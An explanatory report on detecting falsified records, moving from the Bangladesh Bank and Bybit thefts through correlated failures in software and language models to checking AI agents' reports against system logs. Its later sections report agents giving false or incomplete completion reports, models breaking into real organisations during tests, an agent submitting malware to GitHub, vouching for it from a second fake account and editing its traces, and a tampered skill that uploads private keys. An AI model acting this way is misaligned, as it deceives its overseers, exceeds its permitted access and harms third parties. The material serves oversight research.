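| 1:13 p.m. | The first $22.7 million leaves one of the four accounts. |
| Friday night | The Fed sends two more queries. |
| Saturday 6 February, 12:30 p.m. | Staff manage to print the messages and discover the orders. |
| Monday 8 February, about noon | The bank's Swift connection works again, and it tells the Fed that the orders were false. |
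| 5:05 p.m. | The bank starts asking RCBC to stop the payments. |
| Tuesday 9 February, 7:11 a.m. | RCBC reconnects to Swift and receives the requests. |
| 9:37 a.m. | The four accounts are almost empty. |

The sources disagree about the number of orders. Das and Spicer report 35, all of which the Fed rejected at first. The lawsuit alleges that there were 36, that the Fed paid one for $20 million at the first attempt, and that the thieves sent 34 again. Huda told the police that the Fed had queried 46. His count may be higher because some orders appeared in more than one message.

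The Fed sent its questions over Swift to the system that the thieves controlled. The lawsuit alleges that the thieves learned what to correct from the Fed's first messages, which were about the missing routing details. Reuters (2016) reported that the four payments to the Philippines were among the orders the Fed had blocked a few hours earlier. Peregrine's regulators had made a similar mistake when they mailed their inquiries to an address that the fraudster had supplied.

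In its later queries, the Fed asked why so many payments were going to individuals. The thieves' sabotage kept staff in Dhaka from seeing these messages, and the Fed did not try to reach the bank in any other way. A former Fed employee told Das and Spicer that clients like Bangladesh often took up to three days to reply to a Swift message, so silence would not have seemed strange.

On Saturday morning the Swift software would not start and warned that a file was missing or changed. When staff finally got the messages to print, they found the Fed's queries about dozens of payments. Huda reported that the bank's own system contained no confirmation that the Fed had deducted money for any of them. This comparison exposed the theft, and staff could make it only because the thieves had removed the confirmations but left the queries.

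### Why most of the money never left

The Fed stopped 30 orders worth about $850 million, an outcome that a person familiar with its handling of them called a "total fluke". According to Das and Spicer, the Fed looked more closely at the orders because RCBC's branch was on Jupiter Street, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran.

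The four payments that went through also contained the name, so it may not fully explain why the others were blocked. According to an internal Bangladesh Bank document described in American Banker's *New York Fed Had 'Major Lapse' in Theft, Bangladesh Says*, the 30 orders were blocked because they lacked details about the recipients. The Fed's general counsel told a member of Congress that, after the five payments, staff had flagged several orders for a sanctions review and had then found them potentially suspicious.

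The $20 million sent to Sri Lanka came back because the thieves had misspelled "foundation" as "fundation" in the name of the recipient, supposedly a charity. According to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, the misspelling led Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment on, and the Sri Lankan bank to query it with Bangladesh Bank.

The Fed could have found better grounds for suspicion in its own records. In the eight months to January 2016, Bangladesh Bank had sent it 285 payment orders, fewer than two per working day, and none was for an individual. Then it received 35 in one evening, mostly for individuals. But the Fed usually looked for unusual payments the day after making them. It handled about $800 billion a day, most of it automatically, and its staff mainly checked for formatting errors, sanctions violations and money laundering.

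### Three weekends

The weekend in Bangladesh is Friday and Saturday, and in the United States and the Philippines it is Saturday and Sunday. RCBC was also closed on Monday 8 February for a holiday. So after Thursday 4 February, the three banks were not all open on the same day until Tuesday 9 February.

On Saturday, Bangladesh Bank emailed an address it had found on the Fed's website to say that its system had been hacked and that all payments should stop. Nobody at the Fed read messages to that address at weekends. Huda also phoned and faxed the Fed, but those numbers were also only for weekdays. The Fed has since set up a 24-hour emergency line for the institutions whose accounts it holds.

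In Manila, the deposits on RCBC's own ledger had already raised an alarm. Somebody had opened the four accounts in false names in May 2015, and they had been dormant since. The central bank's 2019 complaint (National Security Archive, 2019) alleges that an operations manager noticed the large deposits on Friday afternoon and reported them. RCBC froze the accounts at about 7 p.m. Manila time, but a senior manager had the freeze lifted within 45 minutes, after the branch manager vouched for the customers.

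The complaint also alleges that branch staff falsified the ledger by recording the $22.7 million transfer as a cash withdrawal by a customer who did not exist. An investigator who relied on that entry would have looked for cash instead of the account that received the money. If the allegation is true, other people who wanted to hide the theft could alter RCBC's ledger even though the thieves in Dhaka could not. A New York appeals court dismissed three of the claims against RCBC in February 2024 but let the case proceed, according to the Inquirer's *RCBC mulls over appeal of NY decision on Bangladesh cyberheist* (2024).

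### Swift's Daily Validation Reports

Swift's network had not been broken into, and Swift had its own copies of the messages. On 11 and 14 February a Swift manager emailed Bangladesh Bank's governor. He had looked at the logs and concluded that somebody had misused a user account inside the bank.

In May, Swift (2016) warned its customers about a similar attack on another bank, which checked its payment confirmations as PDF files. The attackers had replaced the program that staff used to open these files with one that removed traces of the fraudulent payments. Attackers can therefore tamper with the software people use to read records, as well as with the stored records.

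Swift's main response for smaller banks was the *Daily Validation Report*, announced in September 2016 for introduction that December. Swift compiles the report from its own copies of a bank's messages and sends it to the bank's payments and compliance staff by a separate channel. A thief who controls the bank's payment terminal can delete messages there but cannot change the report. Swift's *Frequently asked questions about Daily Validation Reports* explains that after a break-in, a bank can no longer rely on its local systems for accurate payment records.

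One part of the report gives the day's totals by currency, country and counterparty, and the other lists large or unusual payments and new combinations of sender and recipient. On the evening of the theft, Bangladesh Bank's report would have included orders for nearly $1 billion, many of them to people it had never paid before. A small theft disguised as a payment to a regular supplier would be much harder to spot in either part.

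A bank also has to choose carefully what it compares the report with. If thieves delete their orders from the local database, the report will contain payments that the database lacks. But if they leave the orders in place, the two will match. The bank can still catch the thieves by comparing the report with a list of approved payments that it keeps on another system, unless they can add payments to that list too.

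Finally, the report arrives only once a day. The magazine *CFO*, drawing on an article in *Computerworld*, pointed out that thieves could send their orders just after Swift produced it.

### What a late comparison costs

Suppose a thief takes over a bank's payment terminal and sends orders at a steady rate of $30 million an hour, starting just after the bank's last comparison. The receiving bank pays each order immediately. The amount that leaves is

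*loss = $30 million × (hours until the next comparison + hours needed to stop payments)*

If the bank compares records daily and takes half an hour to stop payments, it loses $30 million an hour × 24.5 hours, or $735 million. The figures in the second column are for a theft that the bank discovers at the start of a weekend, when it cannot reach anyone for 48 hours.

| When the bank compares the records | Loss if stopping takes 30 minutes | Loss if stopping takes 48 hours |
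|---|---|---|
| Once a day | $735 million | $2,160 million |
| Once an hour | $45 million | $1,470 million |
| After each payment | $15 million | $1,440 million |
| Before each payment | none | none |

Few accounts hold $2 billion, so the thief would often empty the account before taking that much. Even so, frequent comparison achieves little if nobody can act on the result. Checking before each payment prevents the loss if the bank holds unmatched orders. But every false alarm then delays a legitimate payment, which is expensive for a bank that sends thousands of them.

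The thieves sent their orders in two bursts. An hourly comparison of the records would have exposed the first burst by about 10 p.m. on Thursday, when the Fed had paid out at most $20 million, which was later recovered. If Bangladesh Bank's terminal had then locked automatically, the thieves could not have sent the corrected orders, and the $81 million would have stayed in New York.

A daily report on Friday morning would have come too late to prevent the payments but early enough to recover the money. When Huda looked at the printer at 10:30, all $81 million was still in the four accounts in Manila, where it was a working day, and the first large transfer out of them came less than three hours later.

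By the time staff discovered the theft on Saturday, $22.7 million had moved. The remaining $58 million stayed in the four accounts for almost three more days because RCBC was closed. Most of the loss therefore came after the discovery, when Bangladesh Bank could not get an effective request to anyone who could freeze the money. The altered records also contributed to this delay, because the damaged Swift system did not work until Monday.

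An earlier request might still have failed. RCBC had lifted its own freeze on Friday, and on Tuesday it didn't freeze the accounts again until more than six hours after it received the requests. By then the accounts held about $68,000. A request to the American banks that passed the money on, or a direct call to RCBC's head office, might have worked better than a message that ended up with the branch.

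### Bybit, 2025: a false description of a real transaction

Victims have much less time to recover stolen cryptocurrency, because no bank can reverse a transfer once the network has accepted it. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, as it had the Bangladesh Bank theft.

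Bybit kept the ether in a wallet that required several people to approve each transaction. They prepared transactions on a web page run by Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and approved them on separate hardware devices. The thieves had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page's code so that it treated Bybit differently from other customers. The page showed the signers a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but it sent their devices a transaction that replaced the program controlling the wallet. Once the signers had approved it, the thieves could empty the wallet without any further approval. (AI agents at OpenAI would later display commands that differed from those they ran.)

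The devices therefore received the real transaction, but in a coded form that a person cannot easily read. The signers relied on the web page to see what they were signing.

Reading the transaction independently would very probably have stopped the theft. Somebody could have copied the coded transaction from a device to a separate computer and decoded it with software from another supplier. They would have seen that it was not a routine transfer of an amount to a known address, but would make the wallet run code from an unfamiliar address with the wallet's full authority. A simpler check would have been to enter the intended transfer on the separate computer, calculate its fingerprint, and compare it with the fingerprint on the device, which would have been different.

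Either check would have failed if the second program had taken the transaction from the altered page, because it would have correctly decoded the harmless version. The program would also have had to show more than the command's label, because the thieves had labelled the command "transfer", which would have reassured the signers. The signers would then have had to refuse a transaction that did not match, even if they were in a hurry and had seen harmless mismatches before.

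More signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same page.

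## Why separately built systems can fail together

Bybit's signers shared a web page, but systems can fail together even when different people built them and they share no parts. The classic evidence comes from *N-version programming*, a method for making software more reliable. Several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method assumes that the versions fail independently, so that one team's mistakes rarely coincide with another's. People who compare records often make a similar assumption.

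### One specification and 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from the same specification and under instructions not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile and output 240 intermediate true-or-false results.

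Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results was wrong or it caused an error such as taking the square root of a negative number.

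| Failures of each program in a million tests | Number of programs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 2, 4 | 2 |
| 53, 62, 71, 80, 92, 97 | 6 |
| 115, 260, 264, 269, 323 | 5 |
| 427, 554, 883, 936 | 4 |
| 1,149, 1,368, 2,297, 9,656 | 4 |

The programs were therefore very reliable individually, with about 700 failures per million tests on average. Even independent programs will sometimes fail on the same input by chance, so Knight and Leveson calculated how often this should happen. If program *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, the probability that none of them fails on a given test is

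*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

*P*₁ = *P*₀ × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂/(1 − *p*₂) + … + *p*₂₇/(1 − *p*₂₇)]

The probability that two or more programs fail on the same test is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. With the failure rates in the table, this comes to about 126 tests in a million. Two or more programs actually failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many.

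| Programs failing on the same test | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

If the failures had been independent, the count would have had a standard deviation of about 11. The observed count was 100.5 standard deviations above the expected count, and rejecting independence at the 99% level required only 2.33.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so classmates thinking alike can't explain the overlap. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one.

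Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but rounding by the computer changed the answer in borderline cases. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, overlooked one of the two cases in which this is true, when the angle they form is 0 degrees or 180 degrees.

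Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. When asked which parts were hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers. Ordinary testing may also remove one-off slips but leave misunderstandings that many people share. The specification probably did not cause the shared failures, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

### The dispute over the result

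Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped propose N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the experiment. They argued that its programs came from a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that a stricter experiment at UCLA had found very few identical faults.

Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA group had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input, and the group had not reported how often that happened. UCLA's 64-page specification had also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

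Mark Joseph, one of the former students, made an objection that matters more for cross-checking. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the versions make *similar* errors at the same time, because different errors produce answers that disagree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no usable answer has also failed. That is true of a missile launcher, but the disagreement would help someone looking for tampering. However, Knight and Leveson had also repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results and got the same failures. Each result was either true or false, so a majority that was wrong about one had to agree on the wrong value.

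The strongest support for their conclusion came from a NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to the reply, programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's, and the researchers ran them on 921,000 inputs. The researchers also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, and their group included John Kelly, one of the critics.

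In Knight and Leveson's experiment, majority voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from about 700 per million to 40. If the failures had been independent, the rate would have been about one per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated it by a factor of about forty. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

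### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those 48 programs made no errors in a million further tests. The other 21 had 429 shared failures, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

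Many of the programs had the same geometrical fault. They had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much bigger than the smallest one that contains the points. Changing the language or the agent often didn't prevent shared failures. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

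Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for it. But more than half of all the failures came from one program, which failed 10,469 times, and any two better programs could outvote it. Voting was much less effective against the shared fault, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

### What a common cause does to the odds

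The same reasoning applies to records. If an actor has a probability *p* of being able to falsify each of *n* records, independently of the others, the probability that it can falsify all of them is *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 20% and three records, this is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that there is also a probability *c* that a common cause puts all the records within the actor's reach at once. The total becomes

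*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

The first term covers the cases in which the common cause occurs, and the second covers the rest. With *c* = 5%, the result for three records is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8%, seven times the earlier figure.

| Records | No common cause | *c* = 1% | *c* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.03% | 5.03% |

The total never falls below *c*, however many records there are. A company with three records and a 5% common cause would gain little from adding two more records, and much more from reducing the common cause to 1%.

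These are the chances that an actor can falsify every record. The actor would still have to make the false versions agree, which the intruder at DigiNotar apparently failed to do.

The formula can also understate the risk because intruders differ in skill. Suppose half of all intruders have a 40% chance of falsifying any given record and the other half have no chance. The average is 20%, which would give a 0.8% chance of falsifying all three records if the falsifications were independent. The actual chance is half of 0.4³, or 3.2%, which is four times as high. This happens without any common cause, because a skilled intruder threatens every record, much as a hard piece of geometry caused trouble for every programmer.

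### Common causes to look for

Four common causes matter most when comparing logs:

| What the records share | How it can spoil them all | A remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator account | Whoever controls it can alter every log it manages. | Keep one record where the account has no rights. |
| A clock | Resetting it gives an event the same wrong time in every log. | Have the system that receives each entry add its own time. |
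| A collection program | It can drop or change an entry before sending out copies. | Record the event at a second point, such as a firewall. |
| An upstream source | Every record repeats the same false information. | Obtain the fact by another route. |

The same administrator accounts could access both of Berkeley's accounting programs. Bangladesh Bank's database and printouts shared a collection program. Peregrine's ledger and bank statements both came from Wasendorf.

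Using separate clocks involves a trade-off, because they drift apart and make entries harder to match, as happened at Berkeley. Keeping both the sender's time and the receiver's time avoids having to choose between separate clocks and a shared one.

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers, besides duplicating parts, look systematically for failures that several parts could share and change the design to remove them. They cite an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system. The equivalent for logs is to trace each record back to the event and note every account, machine and program on the way. Anything that appears on every path could make all the records fail together.

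### When language models read the records

Two people or programs that read the same records can also make the same mistake. These readers are now often language models, and investigators of the July 2026 incident at OpenAI even used one that had taken part in the incident. A second model is useful only if it catches what the first one misses.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used existing answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often models make the same mistake. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

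| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more in their mistakes, but only by two to seven percentage points after adjusting for other factors such as accuracy. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also agreed more in their mistakes.

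Agreement on wrong answers can easily exceed the rate expected from random choice, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who had never met might well choose the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy:

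*similarity* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, the similarity is 9.7/34.7, or 0.28. Zero means no more agreement than independent models would have, and 1 means complete agreement. (The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer.)

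Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more alike. In a second experiment, nine models judged the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model did better, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues say they have not shown that similarity causes the higher marks.

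### How much a panel of models adds

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation *r* of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth:

*effective votes* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

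As with records that share a common cause, adding more judges helps only up to a limit. At this correlation, a panel of any size is worth at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. The panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while nine independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But the nine judges were also equivalent to only two independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two replies.

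Other studies found similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

A wrong answer key could make models appear to share errors, since two models that gave the right answer would both be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this with 15 small models on estimation questions. About 5.5% of the questions had suspect answers in the key, too few to explain most of the shared errors.

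### Does a stronger or different model help?

The evidence conflicts on whether stronger models make more similar mistakes. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. The stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, the opposite of what Kim's and Goel's groups found.

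The different tasks may explain this. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, and good models may tend to pick the most plausible one, while a program can go wrong in many ways. Multiple-choice errors can also reflect a preference for particular answer letters, which *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill. That pattern depended mostly on one small model, so it probably explains little of the agreement that Kim and colleagues found.

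Even in the programming test, the failures were far from independent. Voting among three or five programs written by different models achieved only about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The figure was about 25% when one model wrote all the programs, so using different models was clearly better than asking one model repeatedly. The failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values.

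Choosing a model from another company does not reliably produce different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a large Qwen model's errors were more similar to a Gemma model's than to a smaller Qwen model's. A second checker helped most when its errors overlapped least with the first one's, though this result is based on only six combinations of models.

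None of these experiments asked models to look for tampering in logs, and many used models that are old by late 2026. An investigator who wants two models to read the same logs should therefore plant alterations, as Dai and colleagues did, and measure how many both models miss. Suppose each model misses 200 of 1,000 altered records. If their errors are independent, both will miss about 40 of the same records, so the second model will catch about 160 of the first one's misses. If both miss 120 of the same records, the second will catch only 80.

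Some alterations, such as a clean cut in a transcript, can go unnoticed no matter how many readers there are. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes detecting when agreement among models is weak evidence and checking those cases against outside sources.

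## Comparing an AI agent's account with what the system recorded

An AI agent usually finishes a task with a short report of what it did, and many users read nothing else. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes several such reports that turned out to be wrong when somebody checked the system itself. In the study, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, each with its own virtual machine, files, command line and email account. They talked to people and to each other on Discord, a chat service.

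### An email that was still in the mailbox

One researcher emailed a made-up password to an agent called Ash and asked it to keep the secret. Ash later revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, so she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, because nobody had finished setting up its mail program. She kept pressing, and Ash suggested resetting the whole account as a last resort, which she approved twice. Ash then reported that it had reset the account and that the secret was gone.

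Ash's owner opened the mailbox on the website of Proton, the email provider, and found the message still there. Ash had deleted only the mail setup on its own machine, which locked it out of its email.

The next day Ash posted an account of the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and wrote that "nuclear options work". Comparing this post with the earlier report would have shown only that they agreed, because Ash had written both. The provider's mailbox was a better check, but it wasn't fully independent either, because Ash could have removed the message there too with a working deletion tool.

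In a second case, Ash had published a document that named six researchers without their consent. One of the researchers told Ash to delete everything it had stored about them. Ash removed the names, email addresses and research descriptions from its memory file and daily logs, showed the researcher a list of the changes, and said that the record was gone. Another researcher then pointed out that Ash had acknowledged knowing the first one in a separate private chat. The whole conversation was still in the model's input for the current session. The list of changes was accurate, but it covered only files, so it didn't support Ash's broader claim that the record was gone.

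A third agent report was incomplete. A researcher asked an agent called Jarvis to list every email that had arrived in a 12-hour period, and it listed six. When he asked it to check again, it listed 18. The first list looked as complete as the second, and only someone with access to the mailbox could have told which was right.

An agent's report can also be true but leave out something important. Somebody asked Ash to keep watching a file for changes. Ash started two background programs and announced "Setup Complete!" without mentioning that both would run forever. A list of the programs running on the machine would have shown both programs.

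The researchers were looking for failures, not measuring how common they are, so these cases give no error rate.

### False reports without concealment

None of these reports was necessarily an attempt to hide anything. *Agents of Chaos* offers no evidence that Ash knew the email was still on Proton's server. Many false reports look more like careless reading than a cover-up.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that ran a linter, a program that looks for mistakes in code. The agent cut the output down to one line, which listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. It then reported "All clean." But a linter can find mistakes without fixing them, so the line showed only that the program had finished. Printing the line beside the claim would have exposed the error.

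*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studied claims of this kind in agents that were under no pressure to lie. It checked the claims against the agents' own tool records, which the agents could already see. Anthropic also scores "false completion claims" in the safety documents it publishes with its Claude 5 models. It acknowledges that one of these models, Opus 5, can pass on claims from *subagents*, the agents to which it delegates parts of a task, without verifying them. An agent can therefore give the user a false statement that it did not make up.

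An agent's plan is another record to compare. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) sorts the steps in an agent's plan, final report and tool-call log into the same six types of action so that the three can be compared. It also cites a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which most problems between developers and agents took extra effort and reduced trust but did no lasting damage.

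All these comparisons assume the log of tool calls is accurate and complete. That is reasonable for finding careless reports, but the comparisons do not help if the log is wrong or leaves out what happened inside a tool call.

### A file monitor outside the agent's machine

A more demanding test compares the transcript with a record from outside the agent's environment. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, using a quirk of Python. Python programs load ready-made code from files called modules, and Python often looks for these in the current folder before its own library. If somebody puts a file with the same name as a module in that folder, Python runs it instead of the real module.

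The researchers planted such a file in a folder where agents had to do a simple data-processing task. Each time the file ran, it wrote a marker to disk and then passed control to the real module, so the task worked as usual. They ran 90 trials with 15 models. The planted file replaced a module that agents usually load themselves in half the trials, and one that other library code loads in the background in the rest.

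The test platform logged the agents' commands and their times, and a monitor outside the agents' environment recorded every file that anyone created, changed, renamed or deleted. The researchers counted the planted code as having run only when both records supported that conclusion. By this standard, it ran in 62 of the 90 trials.

| In the 62 trials where the code ran | Trials |
|---|---|
| Final report did not mention the problem | 49 |
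| Final report mentioned it and did not deny that the code ran | 10 |
| Final report mentioned it but denied that the code ran | 3 |
| Marker still on the disk at the end | 52 |
| Marker deleted | 6 |
| Marker overwritten | 4 |

In the three trials with a denial, the monitor had recorded the code running 2, 6 and 19 times. In the ten trials with a deleted or overwritten marker, someone who inspected only the final state of the disk would have missed it. In one trial the planted code never ran, but the agent happened to save its own report under the marker's name, so a check for that filename alone would have raised a false alarm.

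Yang and colleagues do not show that any agent was covering its tracks. One agent overwrote the marker with a summary of its work, apparently by accident, and an agent may delete a stray file just to tidy up. The three denials are more troubling because those agents had noticed something was wrong. But an agent can know about a suspicious file without realising that a library has loaded it.

The study included only three trials per model in each half, all with one program for driving agents, so it provides little evidence about any particular model. The main point holds despite the small sample, because an agent's report that the code had never run was false when the monitor had recorded 19 runs.

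### Three break-ins in Anthropic's tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In six of them, Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations.

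The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, everything was simulated and Claude had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had misunderstood each other and unknowingly left the machines connected to the internet.

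| Model | Runs | What it did | When it saw signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | carried on |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and Claude used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company | concluded that it was still in a simulation |
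| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | stopped |

Anthropic began reading the transcripts on 23 July, stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had found all three incidents in them by the next day. The earliest incidents dated from April, so evidence of them had been in storage for about three months.

Anthropic does not describe comparing the transcripts with a second record, but it says that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or the network logs more thoroughly. The network logs would have been the easier place to start. A sealed test should make no outside connections except traffic to the model, so one unexpected line in a firewall's log is enough to show that the test is not sealed. A reviewer doesn't need to match that line to a tool call or interpret the model's reasoning.

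Claude's reasoning was hard to interpret in the PyPI case. Claude noted early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because it did not recognise the certificate authorities that secured its connections, and partly because the machines gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof. A reviewer who trusted this reasoning would have judged the run harmless. PyPI's records or a log of the connection would have shown whether the package was published to the real PyPI.

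By the time Anthropic published, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusions. It was still trying to contact the third. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the malicious package after it had been available for about an hour.

The count of six therefore includes only runs that could be detected from the transcripts. If a script had contacted an outside system without printing anything, the transcript might have contained only the command that started the script. Anthropic was also investigating itself, but it said it was discussing an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR would have access to all the transcripts.

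### An alert about Tor traffic

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, first learned of one incident from a network record. According to its *Incident Report* (August 2026), security staff noticed data leaving a test machine on 28 July through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the team running the test began reviewing the agent's actions. They found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, where programmers share and review software. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run.

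Over the following days, AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the test with automatic scans and by hand. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions had begun on 25 July, so AISI took about three days to discover them, whereas the oldest incidents at Anthropic took about three months to discover.

The detection was partly luck. The agent set off the alarm because it used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so an ordinary connection to GitHub would not have stood out and might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch these tests as they ran.

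SC Media reports that a member of the public also noticed the code and warned the project's maintainer that it contained malware, and the maintainer refused to accept the code. Willison (2026), a software developer who summarised AISI's technical report on his blog, writes that the agent denied the accusation from one GitHub account, then used a second account, posing as a different person, to say that it had reviewed the code and found no malware. The first account thanked the second for its "independent verification". According to AISI, the agent also edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless.

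In the GitHub discussion, two people appeared to agree with each other. The transcript showed that one agent controlled both accounts and had planned to wait a few minutes before posting the second comment so that it would look like independent feedback. As with the replies from Wasendorf's post office box, the agreement was worthless as evidence because both statements came from the same source.

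AISI told GitHub and other affected parties about the activity. Its investigation found no resulting harm.

### Matching a transcript with system events

AISI could combine a network alert with the transcripts by hand because there were only 122 runs. A company that runs thousands of agents a day needs software to do it. AgentSight, the matching tool described earlier, reads the agent's messages to and from the model while they are briefly in plain text inside the encryption library. It also receives a notice from the Linux kernel whenever the agent, or a program the agent has started, runs another program, opens a file or makes a network connection. Neither method requires changes to the agent's code.

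Tracing an attack from Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, shows how the pairing works. Coding agents can load *skills*, which are folders of instructions and scripts for particular kinds of task. Somebody has altered a skill for checking citations, so that it tells the agent to run a script called `sync_cache.sh`. The script uploads the user's private keys and then checks the citations as expected. The transcript contains one successful tool call. The times below are invented, but a tool like AgentSight could link the events to the model's reply as follows:

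| Time after the reply | System event | Link to the reply |
|---|---|---|
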